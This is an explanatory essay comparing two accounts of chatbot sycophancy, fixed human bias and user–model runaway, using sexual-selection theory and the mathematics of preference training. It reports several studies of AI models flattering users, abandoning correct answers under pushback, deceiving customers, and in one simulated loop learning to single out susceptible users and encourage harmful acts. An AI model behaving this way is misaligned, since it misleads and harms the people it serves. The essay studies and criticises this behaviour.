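# Do chatbots flatter because of fixed human biases, or because user tastes and model behaviour escalate each other?

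## What are the two explanations?

In research on AI chatbots, sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing and are then trained further to make their answers useful. Part of this further training rewards the model for answers that people prefer. Recent research mostly treats sycophancy as a by-product of that reward, since people tend to like agreement and a model trained to give them what they like ends up agreeing too much.

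That account allows two explanations. People's liking for agreement may have stayed the same while models got better at satisfying it. Or flattering models may change what people like, and those changed preferences then shape the next models. Biologists have argued for decades over a very similar question about frog calls and peacock tails. They call it sensory exploitation when an ornament evolves to suit a fixed preference, and runaway selection when the ornament and the preference escalate each other. No published study seems to have tested the two explanations against each other on chatbots, so the comparison with biology is an analogy, and parts of it fit badly.

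### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose a woman pastes a short story into a chatbot and says she has worked on it for two years and will send it to literary agents tomorrow. On page nine, the narrator's dead brother appears at a wedding, an oversight by the writer. The chatbot replies that the story is beautifully controlled and ready to send. This reply is sycophantic, but it would have been correct and useful if the story had been ready.

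So agreement alone cannot be the fault. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of herself, the answer moves towards that cue, and the move sacrifices accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that was due. The test for the third condition is whether "a knowledgeable, honest, objective advisor" would have said something materially different. An honest editor would have mentioned the brother. Warmth passes this test, since the editor could admire the two years of work and mention the brother in the next sentence. But an answer can fail without containing anything false, for instance by praising the prose, which may be good, and leaving the brother out.

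Researchers agree less about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). Though 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they disagreed about what it includes. Most counted open flattery of a person, but they often did not count softened criticism. Of the papers, 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's checkable error, and only one dealt with answers that apply a lower standard, without saying so, out of deference to the user's supposed abilities.

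The choice of measure can reverse a result, which matters when judging whether sycophancy is growing. Ye and colleagues point to two standard tests that rank Google's Gemini at opposite extremes. It is the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which checks whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice.

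In the dictionary sense, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. Ye and colleagues do not assume that a model has this motive, since in most studies nobody can observe one. The biological explanations do not need a motive either. A male frog's call can exploit a female's hearing without the male planning it.

### How preference training works

Preference training adjusts a model to give answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments scores highly. In its classic form, it starts with a chatbot that can already answer questions. The developers have it produce two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. A rater is anyone whose judgments of answers are used in training.

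After collecting many such comparisons, the developers fit a reward model. This is a second model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They set it so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher than the answers raters passed over. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

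If responses A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If A leads by one point, its chance is about 73%. The formula has no separate term for truth, so anything that sways raters can raise the score, including accuracy, length or a compliment.

Next the developers adjust the chatbot. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm changes the chatbot's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, because a chatbot trained only to maximise its score tends to produce odd text. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons, and some developers use an AI judge instead of people for part of the rating.

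Then the company releases the model, people use it, and the next round begins with new comparisons. The two explanations differ on whether the last model has changed the tastes of the raters in the new round.

It matters which raters a company relies on. Paid annotators work through a queue of prompts, often with written guidelines that ask for fact-checking, and usually have little personal stake in the answers. Users who tap a thumbs-up are judging replies about their own essays or family quarrels, in a second or two and without guidelines, so flattery probably does better with them. They have also been talking to the model they vote on, perhaps daily, so if it has changed their taste, their votes will directly reflect the change. Annotators' tastes could shift too, through their own use of chatbots or the number of answers they read, but guidelines may still keep their ratings steady.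 Users who can't stand flattery may also stop using the product, which would tilt the votes further towards flattery even if nobody's taste had changed.

### Exploitation, runaway and resistance in animals

Sexual selection is the spread of traits that help an animal win matings and fertilise eggs. In many species males display and females choose, which raises the question of where the females' preferences come from and whether they change as the displays do.

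Under sensory exploitation, the preference comes before the trait. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, explains that females have a sensory bias that evolved for other reasons, such as finding prey, and males later evolve a trait that happens to match it. The túngara frog has long been the favourite example. A male calls with a whine and can add a short, rough "chuck" at the end, which females like. In playback experiments, females of a related species whose males never chuck also preferred their own males' calls with three chucks added. The preference therefore seemed to be older than the chuck.

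Ron then retested the idea with more species and reached a different conclusion. The earlier reconstruction of the frogs' history had relied on female preferences from only two species of the genus. In the larger sample, the chuck and the preference for it seem to have arisen together several times among close relatives. Ron found no support for exploitation in these frogs, which had been the textbook case, and judged the pattern compatible with runaway or with a process in which the chuck advertises good genes. Biologists have other candidates for sensory exploitation, including swordtail fish.

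The geneticist Ronald Fisher set out the runaway explanation in the early twentieth century, and the 2022 article *Darwin Versus Wallace* gives the modern version. Some females prefer an ornament, say a long tail, and mate with long-tailed males. Their young tend to inherit the genes for both the tail and the preference. Long-tailed sons win more mates, which spreads the preference along with the tail, and a stronger preference gives long tails a bigger advantage. The tail and the preference both grow until the tail reduces males' chances of survival too much. The ornament need not signal anything useful. *Inferred Attractiveness*, a 2023 article on mate choice, defines the process as one in which preferences grow through their genetic link with the trait and bring no further benefit.

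Wilkinson and Reillo (1994), in *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait*, looked for that link in stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. For 13 generations they bred some lines from males with wide eye spans and others from males with narrow ones. Although they selected only on the males' eye spans, females from the narrow lines ended up preferring narrow males, while females from the wide lines and from an unselected population preferred wide ones. This is good evidence for the connection that runaway requires, but it doesn't show a runaway, because the experimenters chose which males bred and the females' new preferences had no effect on selection.

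A third possibility is that exposure to a trait makes the choosers like it less. Biologists call this antagonistic or "chase-away" coevolution, after Holland and Rice's *Chase-Away Sexual Selection* (1998). Males evolve a display that exploits an existing bias in females and leads them to mate in ways that harm them. Females then evolve resistance, meaning that they respond less to the display. Males need a stronger display to get the same effect, and the cycle repeats.

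Sakaluk, Avery and Weddle (2006), in *Cryptic Sexual Conflict in Gift-Giving Insects*, studied this in decorated crickets, whose males give females a lump of jelly to eat at mating. Female house crickets, whose species has no history of such gifts, took longer to mate again when offered the same jelly. In decorated crickets, whether the female ate the gift made no difference to remating. To rule out sperm as the cause, the researchers made sure that every female in the follow-up test received a full dose. They think the jelly contains something that reduces the female's interest in other males, and that female decorated crickets have evolved resistance to it. This conclusion rests on a comparison of two species, because nobody observed the resistance evolving. More direct evidence comes from *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour* (2024),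 in which decorated crickets evolved in populations with a surplus of males or females. How long a female fed on a gift came to depend on both her own population's history and that of the population the gift came from.

Sakaluk and colleagues also contrast how attraction to the trait changes under each model, which is the difference that matters most for chatbots. Attraction should fall under resistance, stay the same under a pure sensory bias, and rise under the family of models that includes runaway. The trait itself can grow in all three cases, so it is a much poorer guide to which one is at work.

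### Carrying the biology over to chatbots

The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Part | In animals | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | Usually the female | The user or rater |
| Trait | A call, an ornament, a food gift | How sycophantic the model is |
| Taste | How strongly she favours the showier male | How much a person favours the more agreeable of two answers, other things equal |
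| Selection | Preferred males father more young | Training makes preferred kinds of answer more common |
| Generation | Parents to offspring | One model version to the next |

The comparison with Fisher's process is weakest on inheritance. In that process, the tail and the taste for it increase together because the same young inherit both. Chatbots and their users have no young in common. A model's flattery can strengthen users' taste for flattery only if people come to like it more after living with it, and this change can affect later models only if users' new judgements reach the training data. Mating links trait and taste automatically in flies, but researchers have to demonstrate that a link exists for chatbots. "Coevolutionary runaway" is therefore a looser term than Fisher's. It means that trait and taste each increase the other, by any route, until something stops them.

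This loosening has precedent. Darwin had no clear concept of genetics, but he thought that ornaments and the taste for them advance together, as *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* (2013) recounts. The article extends the idea from animal display to human art.

Also, the people who choose between responses in training may not be the people who use the chatbot. This has no real parallel among crickets, since a female cricket lives with the results of her own choice. A paid annotator may help shape a model she never uses, and a devoted user may never rate a response. If training doesn't draw on the preferences of the people whose tastes change, user tastes and model behaviour can't escalate each other.

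Developers can intervene, too. They can rewrite the guidelines, discard a batch of votes, test a new version for sycophancy before release, or withdraw it afterwards. In this respect preference training looks more like the fly experiment, where people picked the breeding males, than like selection in the wild. Peacocks stop evolving longer tails when the extra length kills too many of them. Chatbot flattery has no such automatic limit, though users may complain or leave, and a company may decide that the flattery has gone too far.

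Lastly, people's tastes change by learning, within a lifetime and conceivably within weeks, whereas a preference in flies takes generations to change. Quick learning could make a feedback loop much faster than Fisher had in mind, and the damage easier to reverse. Learning also complicates the word "fixed". *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) counts learned biases among those that a signal can exploit, alongside biases built into the eye or ear. By that standard, a model could exploit a liking for agreement whether people were born with it or picked it up at school or from polite colleagues. Sensory exploitation requires that the liking existed before the flattering models did and does not change in response to them.

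### How flattery began and what makes it grow

How chatbots came to flatter is a separate question from what keeps them flattering or makes them flatter more. Frame and Servedio (2012) make the same distinction in biology. In *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*, they argue that an account of a preference is incomplete until it explains both how the preference began and how it later evolved.

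Their own results show that a sensory bias can start the evolution of a display without causing a runaway. They modelled a population in which females already favour conspicuous males because of such a bias, then tested whether sexual selection would spread a gene that strengthens the preference. In a single population, the gene's frequency rose by no more than 0.0025 in 10,000 generations in the cases they ran. Of the more elaborate versions, only one, with two partly isolated populations, allowed the strength of the preference to evolve. These numbers don't apply to chatbots, because the obstacle in the model was a very weak genetic association, and people can learn to like something without one.

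A trait can also grow more exaggerated while the taste for it stays the same. Lindsay and colleagues argue that a bias in the receiver is enough both to start an exaggerated signal and to drive it further, even if the receiver doesn't coevolve. They propose that biologists assume this by default unless there is good reason to think otherwise. Others in the field want Fisher's process as the default, so the matter is not settled. Chatbots could likewise become more flattering from one version to the next, even if people's taste for agreement never changed, because developers trained harder on that taste.

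The two explanations can also apply at different stages. The chase-away model begins with exploitation and continues with resistance, and *Inferred Attractiveness* allows that runaway and sensory bias could work together as well as separately. For chatbots, it is quite plausible that an old liking for agreement starts the flattery, and that people's experience of flattery then strengthens that liking, weakens it, or leaves it unchanged. Evidence that people enjoyed agreement long before chatbots existed would go a long way towards explaining how the flattery started. It would leave the later course almost entirely open, since runaway and resistance both need some initial liking.

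## How can training on a fixed human bias produce flattery?

Training can turn a model that flatters occasionally into one that flatters most of the time, even if raters have only a mild, unchanging preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mathematics for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training. The derivation keeps the raters' preferences fixed, so it is a clear case of sensory exploitation. It covers only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, not other sycophancy such as praise for a weak short story.

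### How training multiplies a small advantage

Take a chatbot that can already answer questions, and a reward model that the developers have finished fitting. Training looks for the version of the chatbot, written $\pi$, that gets the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the new version's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new version's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the formula penalises that distance. $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. A small $\beta$ makes the penalty heavy, so the model hardly moves, while a large $\beta$ lets training move the model much further to increase the reward.

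For any one prompt this problem has an exact solution. The trained model gives each answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So ideal training only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. Higher-scoring answers get a bigger multiplier, and an answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero.

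Suppose a user says, wrongly, that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The starting model endorses this claim in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Suppose also that every endorsement scores 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the usual formula for turning scores into choices, raters would then pick the endorsement about 62% of the time, a fairly mild preference. Training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, at pressure 1, and by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, at pressure 4. These numbers are only illustrative, but the arithmetic follows from the solution above.

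| Optimisation pressure | Chance that a rater prefers the endorsement | Share of answers that endorse the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 62% | 20% |
| 1 | 62% | 29% |
| 2 | 62% | 40% |
| 4 | 62% | 65% |
| 8 | 62% | 93% |

Real answers don't come with only two scores. For the general case, let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

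$$\text{share after training} - \text{share before} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)$$

The covariance is computed over the starting model's answers. It is positive when endorsements tend to have larger multipliers, so sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when endorsements are over-represented among the answers that training boosts most.

Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side also equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$. Here $p$ is the starting share of endorsements, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers for endorsements and corrections. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so training has little to amplify in a model that reliably corrects false claims. If the model had endorsed the muscle claim in 1% of answers instead of 20%, pressure 4 would have raised that share only to about 7%.

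Under light pressure, the change in sycophancy is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the gap between the average reward of endorsements and the average reward of corrections. A little training therefore raises sycophancy if endorsements score higher on average (the mean-gap condition). In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 8 points at pressure 1, close to the exact figure of 9.

Averages can mislead when the pressure is high, though, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few top scores. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth is so well explained that it scores 2. Endorsements average 1 and corrections 0.2, and at pressure 1 the share of endorsements rises from 20% to 29%. At pressure 3 it falls to 11%, because the excellent corrections now make up most of the answers. So with fixed tastes, more pressure can also make a model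 less sycophantic, depending on which answers score highest.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot on it at all. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the winner. The change in the share of endorsements is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. A larger $N$ plays the same part as a larger $\beta$, since the winner comes from further up the range of scores. In the two-score version of the muscle example, a single endorsement among the candidates is enough to win. With four candidates the user gets an endorsement 59% of the time, and with sixteen, 97%.

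### How raters' bias gets into the score

Optimisation amplifies a gap in scores that already exists. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons in which a rater chooses between an endorsement and a correction of the same false claim. For each pair, they convert the probability that raters prefer the endorsement to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for an even split and about 0.5 for a 62% preference. Then they average over pairs. If raters' choices follow the formula that the reward model assumes, and there is unlimited data, this average equals the average gap in reward. A reward model that works perfectly can therefore still score endorsements higher, because raters lean towards agreement.

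Raters' real choices won't fit the formula exactly. For example, someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. A large enough bias towards endorsements still guarantees a gap in the same direction. How large the bias must be depends on how badly the reward model misjudges these pairs.

Training doesn't always increase sycophancy when endorsements win most comparisons. Log-odds become very large in magnitude near 0% and 100%, so a few answers that raters strongly reject can cancel out many mild wins. Suppose nine in ten endorsements beat a correction 62% of the time, and the tenth is so reckless that it wins only once in 200 comparisons. Endorsements still win 56% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections, so light training would reduce sycophancy. This seems reasonably hopeful, because raters who tolerate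 small flatteries but strongly reject dangerous ones may protect a model better than you would expect from their overall voting record.

A rater may know that a claim is false and still pick the answer that endorses it, because that answer is kinder and saves face. Or she may believe the claim herself and pick the answer she thinks is right. Such shared mistakes should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as when a company trains on its users' votes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback collected this way produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they did not test it.

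### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests and added a user who leans towards a wrong answer, or who replies to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model generate 128 answers, 64 with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models of quite different sizes, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

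The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. That is a lot of prompts on which to score an error above its correction, but corrections scored higher on most prompts, so a reward model doesn't seem to apply a blanket rule in favour of agreement.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts what optimisation does. They divided the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher, had a different chatbot answer them, and used best-of-N to choose among its answers. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the winners, this mostly confirms that the mathematics holds for messy real scores. In a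 separate comparison on all the prompts, a version of that chatbot with full preference training was more sycophantic than the version without it. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it involves actual training.

The main problem with the 30–40% figure is that it may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user probably also writes in a warmer and more confident tone, and reward models may score that tone highly whatever the answer says. The researchers acknowledge this, and did not control for length or for how emotional the wording was. A few prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

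### Sycophancy from other sources

The mechanism amplifies any flattery already present in the starting model, and recent work suggests that there is often a good deal of it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In instruction tuning, which comes before any preference training, a model learns to imitate example answers. On three tests of sycophancy, the instruction-tuned copies already reached at least 92% of the preference-trained copies' scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

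This counts against the common view that most sycophancy comes from preference training. It's less of a problem for the theory, which allows training to increase or reduce sycophancy. Human taste may also have entered earlier, because larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. As a preliminary check, they looked at one dataset of human preferences, which scored lower on their internal measure of sycophancy than the data the studied models had trained on. This doesn't support the idea that human votes were the hidden source, though one dataset can't settle the matter.

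Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, did find a big jump at the preference stage. In OLMo 3 7B, also one of Yang and colleagues' three models, the rate of abandoning a correct answer under pushback rose from 12% to 32%. But the jump had little to do with people liking agreement. In half of the preference data, the "preferred" answer always came from a large model and the "rejected" answer from a tiny one, and the large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. OLMo seems to have picked up the difference between the two models from harmless-looking answers, without seeing an example of either one giving in.

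The same model's score on Yang and colleagues' own pushback test rose by only 3.3 points at the same stage, so the result depends heavily on the questions and on how the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think that researchers have also been treating two behaviours with different origins as one. Across five model families, even versions trained only to predict text shifted towards a claim made by someone in the prompt, and they shifted more when that person was a professor than when it was a stranger with a record of being wrong. The second behaviour, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, was mostly absent from those versions but present in every later one tested. It appeared by instruction tuning, and preference training reduced it in one family.

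So a fixed human bias is enough to produce sycophancy, at least under ideal conditions, but it probably isn't the only cause. How much it contributes to sycophancy in the large commercial models is unclear, since their developers don't publish copies of the models from each stage of training.

### Rising flattery with unchanged tastes

In the muscle example, the share of endorsements more than tripled between the starting model and pressure 4 while raters' taste stayed the same. Flattery could therefore rise for years if a company trained each release harder than the last, so a rising trend doesn't by itself show a runaway. Showing that would also require knowing whether optimisation pressure rose over the same period, which companies rarely disclose.

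The nearest thing to a controlled demonstration is a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which replaced human raters with an AI judge that followed a written rubric. Some rubrics emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and matching ones emphasised its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model under each rubric and measured how often it agreed when it should have objected. Models trained under the agreeable rubrics did so more often than their counterparts, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

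The judge worked from the same text throughout, so its preferences could not change and longer training must account for the growth. The effect is modest, at about 40% inappropriate agreement compared with 37%. The researchers had also picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. Among values picked at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

Training has had much larger effects on a behaviour close to sycophancy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often models made positive claims that the facts did not support, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was negative. This isn't quite sycophancy, because good news is pleasant to hear whether or not the user has expressed a belief, but it shows how much training for satisfaction can change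 a model's behaviour.

Besides pressure, a developer can change the balance between reward signals, since most companies combine several. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than endorsements, while users' votes score endorsements 1 point higher. If votes get a fifth of the weight, corrections still lead by 0.2 and training reduces sycophancy. Raising that share to half puts endorsements ahead by 0.25, so the same training increases sycophancy.

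Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Users in small tests before the release had seemed to like the new version. Their tastes could hardly have shifted much by then, so the simpler explanation is that training gave more weight to users' existing liking for agreement.

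OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), leaves open the possibility that users change. The company wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. That could mean that users tire of flattery or come to depend on it.

A product can become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user before the user's message, much as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement increased in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in the worst case. A company that switches on memory for all its users could see a similar rise without any change in users' tastes.

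Differences between companies' models also suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how much a model's expressed confidence in a claim shifts with the user's. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in ordinary conversation, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, meaning its answers moved about 28% as far as the user's stance did. The two companies' users may differ somewhat in how much they like agreement, but a difference that large seems unlikely, so training is the more plausible reason for most of the gap.

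### Why training on users' votes is not yet coevolution

When a company trains on its own users' votes, changes in their tastes can influence the next model. But training on votes doesn't show that tastes have changed. They have changed if the same person, shown the same two answers, would choose differently after using the model for a while. If she wouldn't, the company is just collecting the same preference repeatedly.

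Repeated rounds of feedback can still increase flattery when the raters' bias stays fixed. In the muscle example, suppose each round of training starts from the previous round's model and applies pressure 1, and raters prefer endorsements 62% of the time in every round. The share of endorsements rises from 20% to 29%, then 40%, 53% and 65%, so four light rounds have the same effect as one round at pressure 4. The rise speeds up at first, from 9 points in the first round to 12 in the third, which makes it easy to mistake for a runaway process. If the company restarted from the original model each round, the share would stay at 29%.

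Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a loop of this kind with simulated users. A small chatbot held therapy-like conversations with users played by another language model, which also supplied their approval or disapproval. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on this feedback. They had decided in advance which users were susceptible. These users came across as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged something harmful that they wanted to do. The other users came across as independent and did not reward such encouragement.

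Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage them, while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. This strategy earns the most approval overall because it gives each group what it rewards. A bias therefore doesn't have to be widespread to shape how a model treats the users who have it, provided the model can identify them. The experiment kept each user's susceptibility fixed from one round to the next, so it is a case of exploitation rather than escalation.

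Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and real people might not respond as a language model predicts. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested this in a different setting, sales. Models trained on simulated customers wrote product descriptions that also made real people more likely to buy, so the simulated customers were evidently similar enough to real ones for training to exploit both. Across three tasks, including sales, small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception.

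Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that newer commercial models also treat users differently according to how they come across. Without a user profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user's message signalled little openness to disagreement, and 14% of the time when it signalled a lot. This suggests that the people who least want to hear a correction are already the least likely to get one, though it doesn't show that the models learned the habit from susceptible users' votes, as the simulated chatbot did. The users in the experiment were synthetic, and each sent only one message to a model. Real users return, and a year of easy agreement might change what they vote for.

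## How could tastes and models escalate each other?

Fisher described his runaway process only in words. In 1981 Russell Lande showed mathematically that an ornament and a preference could escalate each other, or influence each other and still stabilise. Lande's feedback loop depends on genes, which chatbots and their users don't share. Later biologists added learning to the loop, which makes it apply much better to chatbots.

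### How an ornament and a preference become linked

In a teaching example from UC Santa Cruz, choosy females mate only with ornamented males, while the other females mate equally often with ornamented and plain males. If half the females are choosy and half the males are ornamented, ornamented males get three times as many matings as plain ones. Two-thirds of the ornamented males' mates are choosy, but none of the plain males' mates are, so the young inherit genes for both the ornament and the preference more often than chance would predict. Lande and Arnold (1985) credit Fisher with supplying this genetic mechanism, which Darwin's theory lacked.

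Lande measured the link with a covariance, $B$. To estimate it, a researcher could mate a series of males and compare their offspring. If the males whose sons have the longest tails also have the daughters who most prefer long tails, $B$ is positive. Another quantity, $G$, measures how much males differ genetically in the ornament itself. As Mead and Arnold (2004) explain in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, the averages then change each generation by

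$$\Delta \bar z = \tfrac{1}{2} G \beta \qquad\qquad \Delta \bar y = \tfrac{1}{2} B \beta$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average ornament, $\bar y$ is the average preference, and $\beta$ is the net force of selection on the ornament, combining its mating advantage with the harm it does to survival. The factors of one half appear because selection acts only on males, who supply half the genes.

In this basic model, selection does not directly favour a stronger preference. Every female mates, and being choosy does her no harm. The preference changes only because its genes are inherited with those of an ornament under selection.

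### When the loop runs away

For any average preference, there is a tail length at which the extra matings exactly make up for the shorter lives. These balance points form a line of equilibria, along which $\beta$ is zero. Chance can move a population along the line because no point on it is more stable than any other. Two populations of the same species could therefore end up with quite different tails and correspondingly different preferences.

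Now suppose tails get a little longer. The population can sustain the longer tails only if preference has also strengthened by $\alpha$, the slope of the line, for each unit of added tail. By the two equations above, preference actually strengthens by $B/G$ per unit. If $B/G$ is smaller than $\alpha$, preference strengthens too little to sustain the longer tails, and growth slows until the population is back on the line. If $B/G$ is larger than $\alpha$, preference strengthens more than enough, so selection favours even longer tails. This runaway speeds up as it goes, and it can also run in reverse, with tails and preferences shrinking together.

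Mead and Arnold think stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because they need less extreme genetic values. A stable outcome can still leave males with huge ornaments and females with strong preferences. So you can't infer runaway escalation just from finding an extravagant trait alongside a matching taste.

Mark Kirkpatrick's simpler 1982 model uses one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. It also has a line of equilibria, but models of this kind can't produce a runaway. A male either has the ornament or lacks it, so the ornament can become common but can't keep growing.

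Critics of Fisher's idea pointed out that being choosy usually has drawbacks, such as lost time or exposure to predators. In many models, even a small drawback shrinks the line of equilibria to a single point, sometimes one with no exaggerated ornament and no preference at all. In later models, runaways can survive such drawbacks. In some of these, the population never settles, and its ornaments alternately grow and shrink.

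A taste for flattery can also be harmful. The woman whose chatbot praised her unfinished story may get a dozen rejections. In animals, a harmful preference weakens even if nobody notices the harm, because choosy females leave fewer young. The writer's taste for flattery will weaken only if she connects the rejections with the praise, and literary agents seldom explain their decisions. Harm therefore probably restrains people's taste for flattery less reliably than it restrains peahens' preference for elaborate tails.

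### How learning can replace the genetic link

Evidence for Fisher's genetic link is patchy. *Darwin Versus Wallace* cites a meta-analysis that found little sign of genetic correlations between displays and preferences, although many of the studies it covered were probably too small to detect them. This would be a problem for the theory if genes were the only possible link.

Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations*, added experience to the model. A female's preference now depends partly on what she inherited and partly on the males she has met. The coefficient $\Psi$ (psi) measures how much a unit of ornament in those males changes her preference. The condition for a runaway becomes

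$$\frac{B}{G} + \Psi > \alpha$$

Even with no genetic link ($B = 0$), the ornament and the preference can run away if $\Psi$ is larger than $\alpha$. If experience makes females less keen, $\Psi$ is negative, and a runaway needs a stronger genetic link than it would without learning. Learning changes whether populations move towards or away from the line of equilibria, but not where the line is.

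Bailey and Moore's main example is a field cricket. In some populations, many males carry a mutation that prevents them from singing, so females grow up in near silence. Females that have heard more attractive songs become choosier, which makes $\Psi$ positive. But estimates of $\Psi$ for different populations of the species range from about −0.6 to 0.4. If experience can strengthen a preference in some crickets and weaken it in others, we can't assume we know which way it works in people who use chatbots.

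Learning also helps to explain how a runaway could start. Suppose an ornament spreads at first because it slightly improves survival. Females then meet more ornamented males, and their preference for the ornament strengthens. The ornament becomes an advantage in mating only after this happens. Flattery could begin in the same way. If a model learned to flatter from its example answers or from another model's output, people would be exposed to flattery that did not originate in raters' liking for agreement. Bailey (2019) applied this approach to social behaviour outside mating, since experience of others also affects aggression, parental care and social learning.

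### A two-line model of chatbots and users

For chatbots we can drop the genes and keep the learning. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

$$\text{trait} = a \times \text{taste}$$

$$\text{next taste} = \text{starting taste} + c \times \text{trait}$$

The trait is the share of a model's answers that are sycophantic, so it can't go above 1. Taste measures how much people favour the more agreeable answer, and is zero when they have no preference. The number $a$ is how strongly taste shapes the model, and $c$ is how strongly exposure to the model shifts taste. A round is one version of the model. Here, $a$ is 0.5 and taste starts at 0.4.

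| $c$ | Loop gain ($a \times c$) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (taste is fixed) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 (exposure strengthens taste) | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| −0.8 (resistance) | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2.4 (exposure strengthens taste a lot) | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

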